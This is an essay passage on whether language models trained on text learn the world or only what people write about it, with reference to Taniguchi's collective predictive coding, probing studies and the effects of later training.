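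A language model is trained on text, so it learns how probable it is that somebody will *write* that the cup fell, which differs from how probable it is that the cup falls. Taniguchi writes that predicting the next word amounts to modelling the probability of observations, but for a language model those observations are text. The two probabilities correspond only if collective predictive coding is true of human languages, and the evidence for that is thin. People also write novels, advertisements and lies, and a model that predicts text well has to predict those too.

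Finding the world's structure inside a model does not settle the matter either. Researchers have recovered information about places and dates from the internal states of Llama-2, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model may not use the information researchers can read out of it. The Othello-GPT experiment is stronger evidence because researchers changed the model's internal representation of the board and saw its moves change. Ramidi and Scharp add that the similar arrangements might come from the methods that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where all the data originate. They reject the idea that the arrangements reveal a deeper level of reality. Taniguchi's proposal doesn't require that idea, since a *collective* model could be true to human experience without being true to anything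 beyond it.

Later training also complicates the proposal. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text matched people's associations somewhat better than the finished assistants did. So the finished assistant is partly a model of its community's language and partly a product of what a company's trainers preferred.

The collective also leaves a great deal unwritten. Xu and colleagues suggest that models do badly on movement partly because people seldom describe it. People rarely write down how far to tilt a full cup while carrying it upstairs, because anyone who might read the description can already do it. Private usage goes unwritten because it concerns so few people. A model trained on all the text in English will have learned what a cup is from millions of strangers, but nothing from this family, which has never written about its crockery.
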